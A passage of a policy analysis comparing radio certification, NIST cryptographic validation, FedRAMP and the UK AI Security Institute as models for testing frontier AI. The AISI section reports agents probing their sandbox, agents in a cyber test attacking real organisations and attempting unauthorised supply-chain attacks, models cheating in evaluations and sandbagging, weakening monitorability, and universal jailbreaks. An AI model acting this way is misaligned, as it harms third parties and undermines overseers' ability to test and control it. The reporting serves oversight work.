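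ARRL, the national association for amateur radio, and the FCC disagreed about whether private approval lowered quality. ARRL called the certifiers' record of errors "abysmal" and said that FCC staff constantly had to set aside their approvals. It cited a video transmitter whose approval it had challenged three years earlier and was still waiting for a decision on. The FCC replied that ARRL had given only one example and that certifiers had generally done "an excellent job". It added that the vast majority of devices passed when certifiers retested them, but critics distrusted that retesting. Neither side produced error rates for similar devices approved by the FCC and by private certifiers, which would be needed to settle the question.

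### Who owns the laboratories

To keep certifiers independent of manufacturers, the 1998 rules effectively barred manufacturers from becoming certifiers, but they barely covered other owners. By 2025, about 75% of certified devices were tested in laboratories in China, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025), and the organisations that accredited laboratories did not consider national security.

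The 2025 order shuts out any laboratory, certifier or accreditation body if a prohibited entity controls it, directs it or owns 10% or more of it. Prohibited entities include companies on several US national security lists and governments that the Commerce Department calls foreign adversaries, such as those of China and Russia. Laboratories, certifiers and accreditation bodies must also disclose every owner with a stake of at least 5%. A privately owned laboratory in China can still take part, but the FCC asked for comments on whether to exclude everyone under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction.

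In 2026, the FCC's *Second Report and Order and Second Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* created a faster review for devices tested in "Trusted Test Labs", which gives manufacturers an incentive to choose laboratories that the government prefers. The FCC defines these as recognised laboratories in the United States, in countries that have mutual recognition agreements with it, or in what it calls reciprocal economies.

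The FCC justified the ban by arguing that these owners could undermine the programme, which is a weaker claim than that they had falsified results. Manufacturers were already using private laboratories before 1998, so the handover of approval did not create the problem. Of the 39 certifiers in 2025, 23 were in the United States and none was in China. But the FCC checked laboratories' competence for years before it asked systematically who owned them, and by then most of the testing was done in China, which it distrusted. Moving that work elsewhere will presumably be expensive and slow for manufacturers. A government laboratory would avoid foreign ownership, but it would answer to domestic politicians.

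### Does the lesson carry over to frontier AI?

The FCC's history fits a common argument that governments should test products that are few, novel and risky, and leave the many routine ones to private testers. Stein and colleagues found much the same pattern across nine industries, including radio equipment. Public bodies did more where risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, the information was sensitive and outsiders could suffer serious harm. But they did not measure whether these arrangements worked, so their comparison describes what governments tend to do and can't show that this is the right approach.

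Private certification may have sped up radio approvals because the tests were mature, cheap and numerous. Of these conditions, frontier AI testing most clearly lacks maturity. A radio laboratory measures a device's emissions by a published procedure and compares them with a numerical limit, so two competent laboratories should reach nearly the same answer. Competent testers can still disagree about whether a frontier model has dangerous capabilities, because the tests for them are not settled in this way.

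Cost is a less decisive factor. A private certifier could easily afford to run standard tests on a model, but it would have more trouble recovering the cost of building new tests for dangerous capabilities.

Low volume is also a problem for certifying frontier AI models. If 32,000 radio applications a year were spread evenly over 40 certifiers, each would get about 800. If AI companies released 40 frontier models a year (an invented number), each certifier would get one. That is too little work to keep a specialist team busy, and competition could hardly lower prices. The many products that other companies build on those models might supply enough work, and their tests could be more routine.

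Another advantage of radio testing is that the test doesn't have to be secret. A manufacturer that knows exactly how a laboratory will measure its device still has to build one that stays within the limits, unless it cheats with a special sample. AI tests often have to stay secret, and if forty private certifiers had the same test, it could leak from any of them. NIST's photographs also have to stay secret, which may be why face recognition testing has stayed with NIST, even though it is mature and covers hundreds of algorithms.

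Mistakes are also easier to correct in radio than in AI. If a certifier wrongly approves a transmitter, the FCC can revoke the approval and stop further sales. An AI tester could check a model after release more easily than the FCC can check a phone, by opening an ordinary customer account. But a developer can change a model on its own servers overnight, and nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights. Retesting 5% of products after sale makes sense when most mistakes cause limited harm, but it makes much less sense when a single mistake could be catastrophic.

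The FCC's gradual handover of approval may therefore be a better model for AI than the private system it ended up with. The FCC reviewed devices itself for decades, then shared approval with private certifiers for about fifteen years, and stopped approving each kind of device only when the test was routine. A government could do the same with AI, handing over standard question-and-answer tests first. This would work only if the tests matured faster than the models changed. Otherwise, almost every new frontier model would be a hard case that the government would still have to handle.

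## Encryption products and cloud services: automated tests, queues and reuse of results

A government can automate a test that has clear right answers, so that testing more companies takes little extra work. NIST has done this for encryption algorithms. It also runs a slower scheme for complete encryption products, in which private laboratories do the testing and government staff review every report. This scheme has had very long queues. FedRAMP, a federal programme for cloud services, tries to save money by letting many agencies rely on one security assessment.

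### Automated tests of encryption algorithms

An encryption algorithm is a published procedure for protecting data. Vendors write their own software to carry it out, and a small mistake can make the result insecure or incompatible with other products. NIST and the Canadian government set up a joint programme in 1995 to check for such mistakes.

NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes the test. A laboratory tells NIST's server what the product can do. For a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, this includes the message lengths it supports. The server generates matching test cases and sends the inputs. The product processes them on the laboratory's side and returns its outputs, which the server checks. A hash function has exactly one right output for each input, so the check requires no human judgment.

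Vendors send NIST only their product's answers, not the product itself, so a leak would expose much less than in face recognition testing, where vendors have to send their software. But NIST can't see where the answers came from, and a vendor could, in principle, produce them with somebody else's correct software. That is presumably one reason only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to a certificate. Anyone can use a free demonstration server to find mistakes beforehand.

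NIST's automated tests save vendors only a small part of the cost of compliance, because vendors still have to get a product ready to pass. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* says that NIST charges nothing for an algorithm test, but that preparation, consultants and the accredited laboratory can easily cost a vendor more than $100,000 in total, and that the whole process takes 12 to 18 months. These are a market research firm's estimates for specialised security hardware, so simpler software may cost less. But NIST writes and marks the test, and its server returns results almost at once, so nearly all of that time and money must go on other things.

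AI developers would like the same arrangement, since a government could test a model on its developer's servers without holding the weights. It would work for tasks that software can mark, such as breaking into a practice computer. But the developer could keep the questions. That hardly matters to NIST in its encryption tests, because its server can generate new test cases from a public specification whenever it needs them.

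### Laboratories test complete products and NIST reviews the reports

A product with a perfect algorithm can still be insecure, for example if it stores its secret keys carelessly. NIST therefore also validates cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does a product's encryption. The current standard is FIPS 140-3, which replaced FIPS 140-2. Federal agencies must use validated modules, so a vendor without a certificate can lose its government customers.

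The vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and sends NIST a report. After the laboratory pays NIST's fee, a government reviewer reads the report and sends comments, which the laboratory and vendor answer. NIST issues the certificate when everyone is satisfied.

For a full review at the lowest of four security levels, NIST charged $8,000 in 2019, $10,000 from December 2021, $14,000 in 2024, and $16,000 in 2025 and 2026. The highest level now costs $19,000. NIST adds $3,000 or $4,000 if a full report takes extra time because it is complex or poorly written, which gives laboratories a reason to write clear ones. Reviewing a change to a validated module costs at most $5,500 before any such surcharge, and some changes are free. (A similar discount would matter a great deal to AI developers, who update their models often.)

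NIST sets these fees to reflect its operating costs, so taxpayers bear less of the cost than in face recognition, where testing is free. But the fees are a small part of what vendors pay. ABI Research says laboratory, consultancy and NIST fees together can easily exceed $200,000 over 18 to 30 months. At $200,000, NIST's $16,000 would be 8% of the total, so abolishing it would still leave the vendor paying $184,000.

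### How the backlog grew

NIST began accepting submissions under the new standard in September 2020, according to *FIPS 140 Validation*, a page from HCAI, a California state health agency. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* counted only 19 completed validations by early 2024. Corsec is a consultancy that sells help with the process, but its count is consistent with NIST's decision soon afterwards to adopt emergency measures.

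Most of the delay came before review began. An Amazon security module waited 329 days for review, and review and comments then took 48 days, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the module, which draws on daily copies of NIST's public list. An Intel module spent 250 of its 341 days waiting, according to sec-certs, and its laboratory had the report back for 40 of the remaining 91 days.

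### Why a small overload causes a long wait

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how waits can get so long. Suppose one team takes a week on average to review a report and works 50 weeks a year, so it can review 50 reports a year. Reports arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others. The team's load, ρ, is the number of reports that arrive in a year divided by the 50 it could review. W is the average wait, in weeks, before a review starts.

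A new report has to wait for all the reports ahead of it, at a week each. W is therefore equal to the average number of reports that are waiting or under review. That number is also equal to the reports arriving each week, which is ρ, multiplied by the weeks each one stays, which is W for the wait plus 1 for the review. So

W = ρ × (W + 1), and therefore W = ρ / (1 − ρ).

| Reports arriving each year (invented) | Load | Average wait before review |
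|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 1 week |
| 40 | 80% | 4 weeks |
| 45 | 90% | 9 weeks |
| 48 | 96% | 24 weeks |
| 49 | 98% | 49 weeks |

Going from 25 reports a year to 40 adds three weeks to the wait, while going from 48 to 49 adds 25 weeks. The team can't use idle hours from a quiet week in a busy one, and near full load it has too few quiet weeks to catch up. At 50 or more reports a year, the queue keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts.

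The formula assumes that review times vary so much that a report already under review needs, on average, another full week. If every review took exactly a week, waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply as the load grew. A larger pool of reviewers also has shorter waits at the same load, because somebody is more likely to be free, but its waits still rise sharply as it nears capacity.

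A small increase in capacity can therefore shorten waits considerably. If the team could review 55 reports a year instead of 50, the average wait with 49 arriving would eventually fall from 49 weeks to about seven. But if 50 reports had already piled up, the backlog would shrink by only six a year and take more than eight years to clear. To clear a backlog quickly, an agency needs a large temporary increase in capacity or some way to do less work on each report.

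In the invented example of six developers and three authorities, 6.6 extra days of delay wiped out a developer's saving. By the same formula, a government AI laboratory that took a week to test each model would cause an average wait of 6.6 days once it was busy just 49% of the time. A government that wanted fast results would have to pay staff to be idle about half the time, or have them build new tests and drop that work whenever a model arrived. AI companies also tend to release models in clusters to match their competitors, which would make the waits longer than the formula predicts.

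### How NIST reduced the backlog

NIST chose to do less work on each report. Gervis (2024) reported in *NIST Announces Availability of FIPS 140-3 Interim Validation Option* that in May 2024 NIST announced a voluntary fast track for modules submitted before January 2024. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, from the testing laboratory atsec, explains that NIST reviewed these modules less rigorously and gave them certificates for two years instead of five. atsec said that the queue was much better by late 2024 and that NIST planned to return to normal reviews in 2025. Some of the work was only postponed, since a vendor that wanted to keep its certificate would presumably need a full validation later.

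NIST is also trying to automate parts of the review. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a joint project with laboratories and companies, including Cisco and Amazon's cloud business, to make reviews faster. *New Publication*, from NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, says that laboratories would submit test evidence in a structured form that computers can process. Reviewers would then spend less time finding out what is missing. In atsec's *Embracing ACMVP at a Crossroads*, a Cisco engineer who worked on the project said that it aimed for uniform and complete evidence, never for instant results like those of algorithm testing. That seems realistic, because a reviewer still has to decide whether a design meets the standard.

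The queue is now much shorter. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* shows 226 modules in process in early August 2026, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows 181 on 30 November. Of the 172 that NIST lists individually, only 13 were waiting for review to begin. Nine of the 13 had joined since late October, and the other four were all SK hynix storage drives. ABI Research's claim that vendors wait nearly two years for a review to begin therefore looks out of date.

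Some of the delay may have moved to later stages. On 30 November, 69 modules were under review, 20 of them since before October. Another 52 were with laboratories that had to answer NIST's comments. One vendor's experience gives a rough idea of the new total wait. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, wrote that SafeLogic had submitted its module on 19 May 2026 and expected a certificate by the end of the year. By 30 November, about six and a half months later, the module had been reviewed and NIST was dealing with the comments.

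Shorter queues matter a lot to vendors because an old certificate can expire while they wait. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* says that vendors without an active certificate were effectively shut out of new federal purchases after 21 September 2026, when certificates under the old standard lapsed. However, NIST's own basic fee has doubled since 2019, and there is no sign that laboratory or consultancy bills have fallen. Those bills pay for skilled people to examine one particular product, so a better-organised government office can do little to reduce them.

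### FedRAMP: one assessment for many agencies

Before 2011, each federal agency separately checked the security of any cloud service it wanted, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created FedRAMP to end this duplicate testing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs it on the principle of "do once, use many times".

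FedRAMP does very little testing itself. Under the original procedure, the cloud company hired a private assessor to examine its service. An agency that wanted the service, known as the sponsor, reviewed the assessor's report and authorised its own use. FedRAMP then checked the file and listed the service for other agencies. A board of officials from three departments could review a service in place of a sponsor, but it took only some applicants. Any later agency could rely on the same assessment, although it still had to issue its own authorisation.

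The best cost figures come from *Cloud Security* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO sent questionnaires to six agencies and 13 cloud companies, and found that most had never properly tracked their spending. Eight companies gave cost estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million, for a total of $12.4 million. Nearly all the agencies' estimates for sponsoring a service fell between $69,000 and $400,000, though a few were as low as $12,000 and one was $706,000.

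These figures aren't comparable, because one company's $367,000 covered only its assessor, whereas a small company's $3 million also covered staff, contractors and changes to its systems. Still, they suggest that the assessment may be a modest part of the total cost. Eight companies told GAO that rebuilding commercial services to meet federal requirements was expensive and slow, and four had to duplicate some security functions in separate commercial and government versions. Two had to change their encryption to meet NIST's FIPS 140-3 standard, which added to their FedRAMP costs. A company has to do this work once, however many agencies accept the result, and would have to do it even if the assessment were free.

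### Did agencies reuse the assessments?

Agencies often reused FedRAMP authorisations. In April 2023, FedRAMP had 300 authorised services, and the 24 largest agencies were using them under 1,478 authorisations, or about five for each service. Those agencies had 390 authorisations in June 2017 and 926 in July 2019. Subtracting one original authorisation for each service from the 2023 total leaves nearly 1,200 cases of reuse. If each reuse spared an agency a $69,000 review, agencies would have saved about $81 million. This is only a rough guess, because nobody measured how much checking the later agencies skipped, or how many would have bought the service without FedRAMP.

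Agencies also bypassed the programme. OMB required them to use it but did little to check that they did. In an earlier survey, GAO found that 15 of the 24 agencies did not always use FedRAMP, and one of them was using 90 cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised. Nine agencies still reported using such services in early fiscal year 2023. Officials at two others, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, told GAO that they had also used unauthorised services, partly to meet special needs and partly because some services were in use before FedRAMP existed.

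The sponsor system discouraged agencies from going first, because each was better off waiting for another to volunteer. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it spent about $380,000 on each service it sponsored. If five agencies used the service, an equal split would have cost them $76,000 each, but the sponsor paid for the whole initial review and the others benefited. Four companies told GAO that they had trouble finding a sponsor, and that agencies wanted their services but not the expense of sponsoring them. A central body with its own budget could solve this problem by paying for the first review, which is a good argument for public funding even where private assessors do the testing.

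### What happens when the shared assessment is weak

When many agencies rely on one assessment, they share its mistakes. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that FedRAMP authorised a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data in late 2024, although its own reviewers had reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". The reviewers had spent nearly five years asking for diagrams of how the product encrypted data moving between servers, but never got what they considered a full answer. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, and one of its officials said no standard existed for the diagrams.

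The Justice Department had approved the product in 2020, and other agencies could adopt it while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. By the end, reviewers felt they had little choice but to approve it, largely because so much of the government already depended on it. FedRAMP attached a warning for prospective users. Allowing wide use before a review is finished saves time, but it can also make rejecting the product impractical.

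The assessors' independence was also doubtful, because the companies they assess choose and pay them. FedRAMP knew this could be a problem and encouraged assessors to share privately any criticism they would not put in their reports. According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, two firms that Microsoft had hired, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get enough information from Microsoft to assess the product properly. An agency that read only the official report would not have known this. Kratos says it stands by its official assessment.

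### The redesign since 2025

GSA announced a new procedure, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Under it, companies no longer need a sponsor. They show measured results against a set of indicators instead of describing their security in long documents, and software does as much of the checking as possible. For example, a company might automatically check that all its staff accounts require a second login step and share the result continuously. Private assessors are still involved.

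Authorisations rose at once, and FedRAMP completed 144 in fiscal year 2025. It says it eliminated its backlog. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reported GSA's estimate that the time for an authorisation had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks. The estimate presumably excludes the months a company spends preparing.

The new procedure can't explain most of this increase. By the end of July 2025, FedRAMP had authorised 118 products that fiscal year (FedRAMP, 2025), but GSA (2025) counted only four from the 20x pilot. Companies had submitted 69 applications under the older procedure in the same period, already a record. FedRAMP was therefore mostly working through old applications faster than new ones arrived.

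FedRAMP did so with fewer people. ProPublica reports that it has roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former workers told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that it now has stronger oversight, and described FedRAMP's role as checking whether companies have supplied enough information for agencies to use. That is a narrower job than deciding whether a service is secure, which may explain some of the extra speed.

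The new procedure itself has moved more slowly. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reports that the first full 20x certificate, at an entry level, came more than 17 months after the announcement. By early November 2026, FedRAMP had issued seven entry-level certificates and one at the level agencies use most, which went to the AI company Perplexity. About 26 other services, including ChatGPT and a government version of Google's Gemini, held certificates from the pilots. Nearly 100 products, including some of Anthropic's, were in the pipeline.

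The pilots also showed how hard it is to decide what a new kind of test should involve. In the second pilot, assessors liked working closely with companies but were unsure how deeply they had to test, according to FedRAMP. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* notes that participants in the first pilot had no interest in reusing security assessments they already had for private customers. This is surprising, since reuse should save them money, but the old reports may have contained too little of the evidence the new procedure required.

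Public figures don't show whether 20x has made compliance cheaper. In February 2026, after public comments, FedRAMP dropped a plan to make companies and assessors report what assessments cost. In July, it stopped publishing figures on how many agencies reuse each authorisation. FedRAMP says that agencies already use the pilot services widely, but admits that it lacks the data to show this. Agencies are supposed to report their own costs under a 2024 OMB memo, which could eventually help, though those reports won't cover what companies spend. Under 20x, companies don't have to find a sponsor and probably wait much less. They still have to build and maintain a service that meets the requirements, and those with older certificates may soon have to pay to move to the new rules, because FedRAMP announced on 1 December 2026 that it would close out the old ones.

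A FedRAMP certificate for an AI product covers how well the company protects government data, not whether the model could help somebody build a weapon. Those who propose copying FedRAMP's procedure for frontier AI would therefore still need to develop tests for dangerous capabilities.

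## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and joint testing with other countries

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds tests for dangerous capabilities and runs them on new frontier models at public expense. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at an international summit in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Taking its tests doesn't meet any legal requirement either, so developers take part only if they think it worthwhile.

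In June 2023 the department had one AI researcher, and by May 2024 AISI had more than 30. AISI now has over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. Beaumont (2025), its director at the time, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. If AISI had spent £66 million in each of its first two years, all of it on testing, testing would have cost taxpayers at most £4.4 million per model. The true figure must be well below that, because AISI also does a lot of research.

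AISI tests how much a model helps with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, and how easily people can get round its safeguards. It also studies whether models could copy themselves, manipulate people or evade their developers' control.

### From access to report

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, is the fullest public account of how AISI tests a model, though some details may have changed since. AISI picks models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones. Before the company hands anything over, AISI staff write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, and senior colleagues and outside advisers comment on them. This leaves less to do during the limited time for testing and makes it harder for anyone to decide, after seeing the results, which ones to emphasise.

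The company then gives AISI access to the model. AISI asks for the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It wants to be able to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model. It also wants internal test results from the company and regular conversations with the company's testers about what the model can do.

Next, AISI's staff adjust the instructions, settings and tools to get the best performance they can from the model. They do this on different tasks from the ones they will score, since otherwise they would overestimate the model's abilities.

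AISI runs automated tests first. In many cyber tests, the model has to find a piece of hidden text in a practice computer system, so software can tell whether it succeeded. For open-ended questions, another language model marks the answers against a rubric written by experts, and AISI uses human experts' marks to calibrate it. Staff then compare the results with scores from people or earlier models. They follow up worrying or surprising results with slower work by hand.

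| Level of testing | What AISI does | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Staff tailor their methods to the model, and experts do some probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Experts probe the model at length, sometimes with trials of how much it helps people | Several weeks |

AISI called this scheme an ideal that it was still working towards.

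The company gets a report before release so it can fix what AISI found. In 2025, according to Beaumont, biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. AISI doesn't tell companies its full testing method. For two years, until it published its first trends report, it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Since then it has published more about individual models, including the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

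### Does this save developers any work?

AISI's testing has probably not replaced much of the testing that developers do themselves. AISI says that its tests complement developers' own, and it asks developers for their internal test results to calibrate its tests, which would be difficult if they had stopped testing. It also tries to work in areas that nobody else covers. There is no public evidence that a developer has dropped a test because AISI had run a similar one.

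In the invented example of six developers and three authorities, this matches the case where no authority accepts the central test. Each developer pays $0.2m more for one more round of secure access. AISI's requests could easily cost more than that, because a company has to prepare a second version of the model and spare some of its best testers to talk to AISI's.

Delay could cost far more. At the invented rate of $0.5m a day, holding back a finished model for a two-week test would cost $7m. But AISI can't stop a release, so a company can release its model without waiting for the results. AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are earlier versions similar enough to the final one. That would remove most of the delay, though nobody has settled how similar the two must be.

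Companies keep taking part, presumably because they benefit. They get expert testing at taxpayers' expense, and some of it would be hard to buy, because government testers can use secret information about weapons and the people who want them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. It is unclear how much of this progress is due to AISI, since the developers build the safeguards. The testers could also still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. But it is cheaper for a developer to learn about a hole before release than after a criminal finds it, so a developer could reasonably think the testing worth the money even though its compliance bill had gone up.

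### Giving away the software

AISI also lowers the cost of testing by giving away software. Inspect, the toolkit it published in April 2024, handles the routine work of an evaluation, such as sending prompts to the model, tracking long conversations, giving agents their tools and marking the answers, so test designers can concentrate on the tasks and scoring rules. AISI added dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024 and a toolkit for running agents in isolated practice systems in August 2025. In June 2026 it released more of the software behind its own tests.

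Inspect saves money in a different way from a government laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 teams would each have spent $100,000 writing similar software, and that AISI spends $1m writing Inspect. The combined saving is $3m, and a forty-first team saves another $100,000 at almost no extra cost to AISI. A laboratory, by contrast, has to find staff and computers for every additional model. Developers can also use Inspect without waiting in a queue or showing their models to anybody.

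The evidence that Inspect has replaced work is stronger than the evidence that AISI's own testing has. Beaumont says governments, companies and academics around the world use AISI's tools, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri also list safety non-profits among the users. Most of these users would otherwise have had to write something similar or find another free toolkit. But nobody has measured the saving, and the largest developers, which had their own testing software before Inspect existed, probably gain the least.

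Inspect also does not do the most expensive part of the work, which is writing hard, realistic tasks about weapons or hacking, and AISI has to keep its most sensitive tasks secret. In the invented example, publishing the whole test saved $10m of a possible $16m. Publishing mainly the software that runs the tests would save less, but it might make authorities more willing to accept each other's results, because a second authority could use the same software to rerun a test and check whether it got the same answer.

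Another free AISI tool, optstop, reduces running costs by ending a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the standard error of the estimate after n attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n). Reducing that to five percentage points takes 100 attempts when the model succeeds half the time, but only about eight when it succeeds 98% of the time. Giving every task 100 attempts would therefore waste most of the computing spent on the easy ones. Stopping early is less useful for rare dangerous behaviour, because a tester may need hundreds of attempts to see it even once.

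### How deep the access goes

The quality of a test depends heavily on what the company lets the tester do with the model.

| What the tester can do | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|
| Question the public version | What an ordinary user can get from it |
| Turn safeguards on and off | How much protection the safeguards add |
| Question a helpful-only version | What the model could do if somebody got past its refusals |
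| Fine-tune the model | What somebody could get out of it with further training |
| Study its internal workings | Possibly, what it is doing when its answers don't reveal it |

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model could give useful help with a dangerous procedure in 80 of 100 attempts but refuses 99 of every 100 requests. A tester with only the public version would see at most one success in 100 requests and might conclude that the model had little ability to help. If somebody found a jailbreak a month after release, the model would start helping 80 times out of 100. A tester with the helpful-only version could find this out in advance, which is why AISI called such access essential, along with control over the safeguards.

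The time allowed for testing matters almost as much as access. In 2026 AISI found that standard tests, which limit how much computing an agent can use, give different results when testers raise the limit. A rushed test is therefore likely to underestimate a model's abilities. AISI also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so testers have to check how a model got its score before they can trust it, and the records agents produce can be very long. A developer that wants a reliable result has to give AISI more access or more time, and either will cost it money.

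Testing may also be getting harder. The usual way to monitor an agent is to have a second model read its actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make this possible were weakening in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. This is a problem for testers as well as for companies that rely on monitoring, because written reasoning can show that a model is cheating or "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly to hide what it can do. If written reasoning becomes less revealing, testers will need other evidence, some of which may require deeper access than companies now give.

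The finding is also a good argument for a central tester, because AISI can compare rival companies' products, as NIST can in face recognition.

### Keeping secrets and containing models

AISI protects companies' secrets partly by limiting who knows them. It divides its staff into groups, keeps a list of who belongs to each, and gives people information only if they need it. Each main company and each pre-release test has a code name. Government rules for commercially sensitive information also apply. AISI regularly hires or assigns specialists to try to break into its systems.

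AISI also has to protect its test questions, so it wants companies to guarantee that they won't log its tests, though it mostly has to trust them to comply.

The models being tested pose a newer security problem. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed-off part of its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation it was in, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

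A worse failure came to light in August 2026. AISI had given agents internet access during a cyber test, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people and organisations. One of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most testing around the start of October.

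AISI's published accounts don't describe a leak of any developer's secrets. But developers also need to trust a tester's competence, and this incident probably weakened that trust, although other organisations had similar ones. The pause shows the risk of relying on one laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models on 22 September 2026, when AISI still couldn't run its most dangerous cyber tests on any model.

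AISI's independence is more mixed. Its vice-chair used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and one of its research directors came from Google DeepMind, with which it has a research partnership that includes joint publications. Such people are hard to replace, and a government that refused to hire them would have a much weaker laboratory. Like private testers, AISI has to stay on good terms with the companies. Yet it publishes unfavourable results about their models. On 28 September 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

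### Setting standards or running tests

In February 2024 Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told the *Guardian* that the institute should set testing standards for others to follow instead of doing all the testing itself. He worried that it would become responsible for examining more models than it could handle. Faculty was helping the institute with its tests, so Warner knew the work, but more testing by private firms might also have brought companies like his more business.

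The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (AISI), had about two dozen researchers at the time and was already working with 22 outside organisations. It responded to the shortage of staff mainly by hiring and by testing only the most capable models. In October 2024, AISI thought the science was too young for an outside test to certify that a model was safe. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the practices that developers most urgently need. AISI hopes this work will later inform formal standards, but says it isn't trying to impose requirements on anyone.

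More than two and a half years after Warner's warning, AISI was still working towards formal standards. That isn't necessarily a failure, because tests for dangerous capabilities were much less mature in 2024 than radio tests were when the FCC handed over approval, and AISI had to run tests to find out which ones worked. But Warner was right about capacity, because a published standard would let many laboratories test at once. AISI's capacity depends on its own staff and computers, and it fell sharply when the riskiest tests stopped in August.

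### Joint tests with the United States and the international network

Testing in several countries could multiply a developer's costs, and governments have tried to avoid this by working together. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. They then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results that November and December.

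A joint test saves the developer most if the two governments share one connection to the model, one set of meetings and one set of tests. In the invented example, each run that an authority gives up saves a developer $0.5m. If the two teams work side by side but bring their own tests, the developer saves only part of that. Neither country required a test, so the joint exercises didn't spare developers any legal duty. They cost developers less than two separate voluntary tests would have, but more than no testing.

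The two institutes still work together. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, then called CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. AISI has also tested models with published weights, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download such models, so governments can test them without the developer's help, and the testing doesn't change the developer's costs.

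A wider network of government institutes dates from 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its current name refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

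In July 2025 the network published the results of a joint exercise on testing agents. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on cybersecurity. The participants ran tasks from public benchmarks on a mix of open and closed models. They mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so the findings are more about methods than about which models are dangerous. No institute could require a developer to take part or another country to act on the results. Singapore's institute and AISI presumably had the most influence, because they organised the work.

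These exercises do not directly reduce developers' costs, but agreement on methods could eventually lead governments to accept one another's results. The network took a step towards this in July 2026, when it finished its first guidance on best practice. A common method would help greatly, because the network's ten members would need 45 separate agreements if they negotiated acceptance in pairs. Radio regulators have gone further and signed agreements to accept approvals from each other's certifiers, while the AI network has so far concentrated on the science.

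### The American request to go first

On 24 September 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. Their sources were a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

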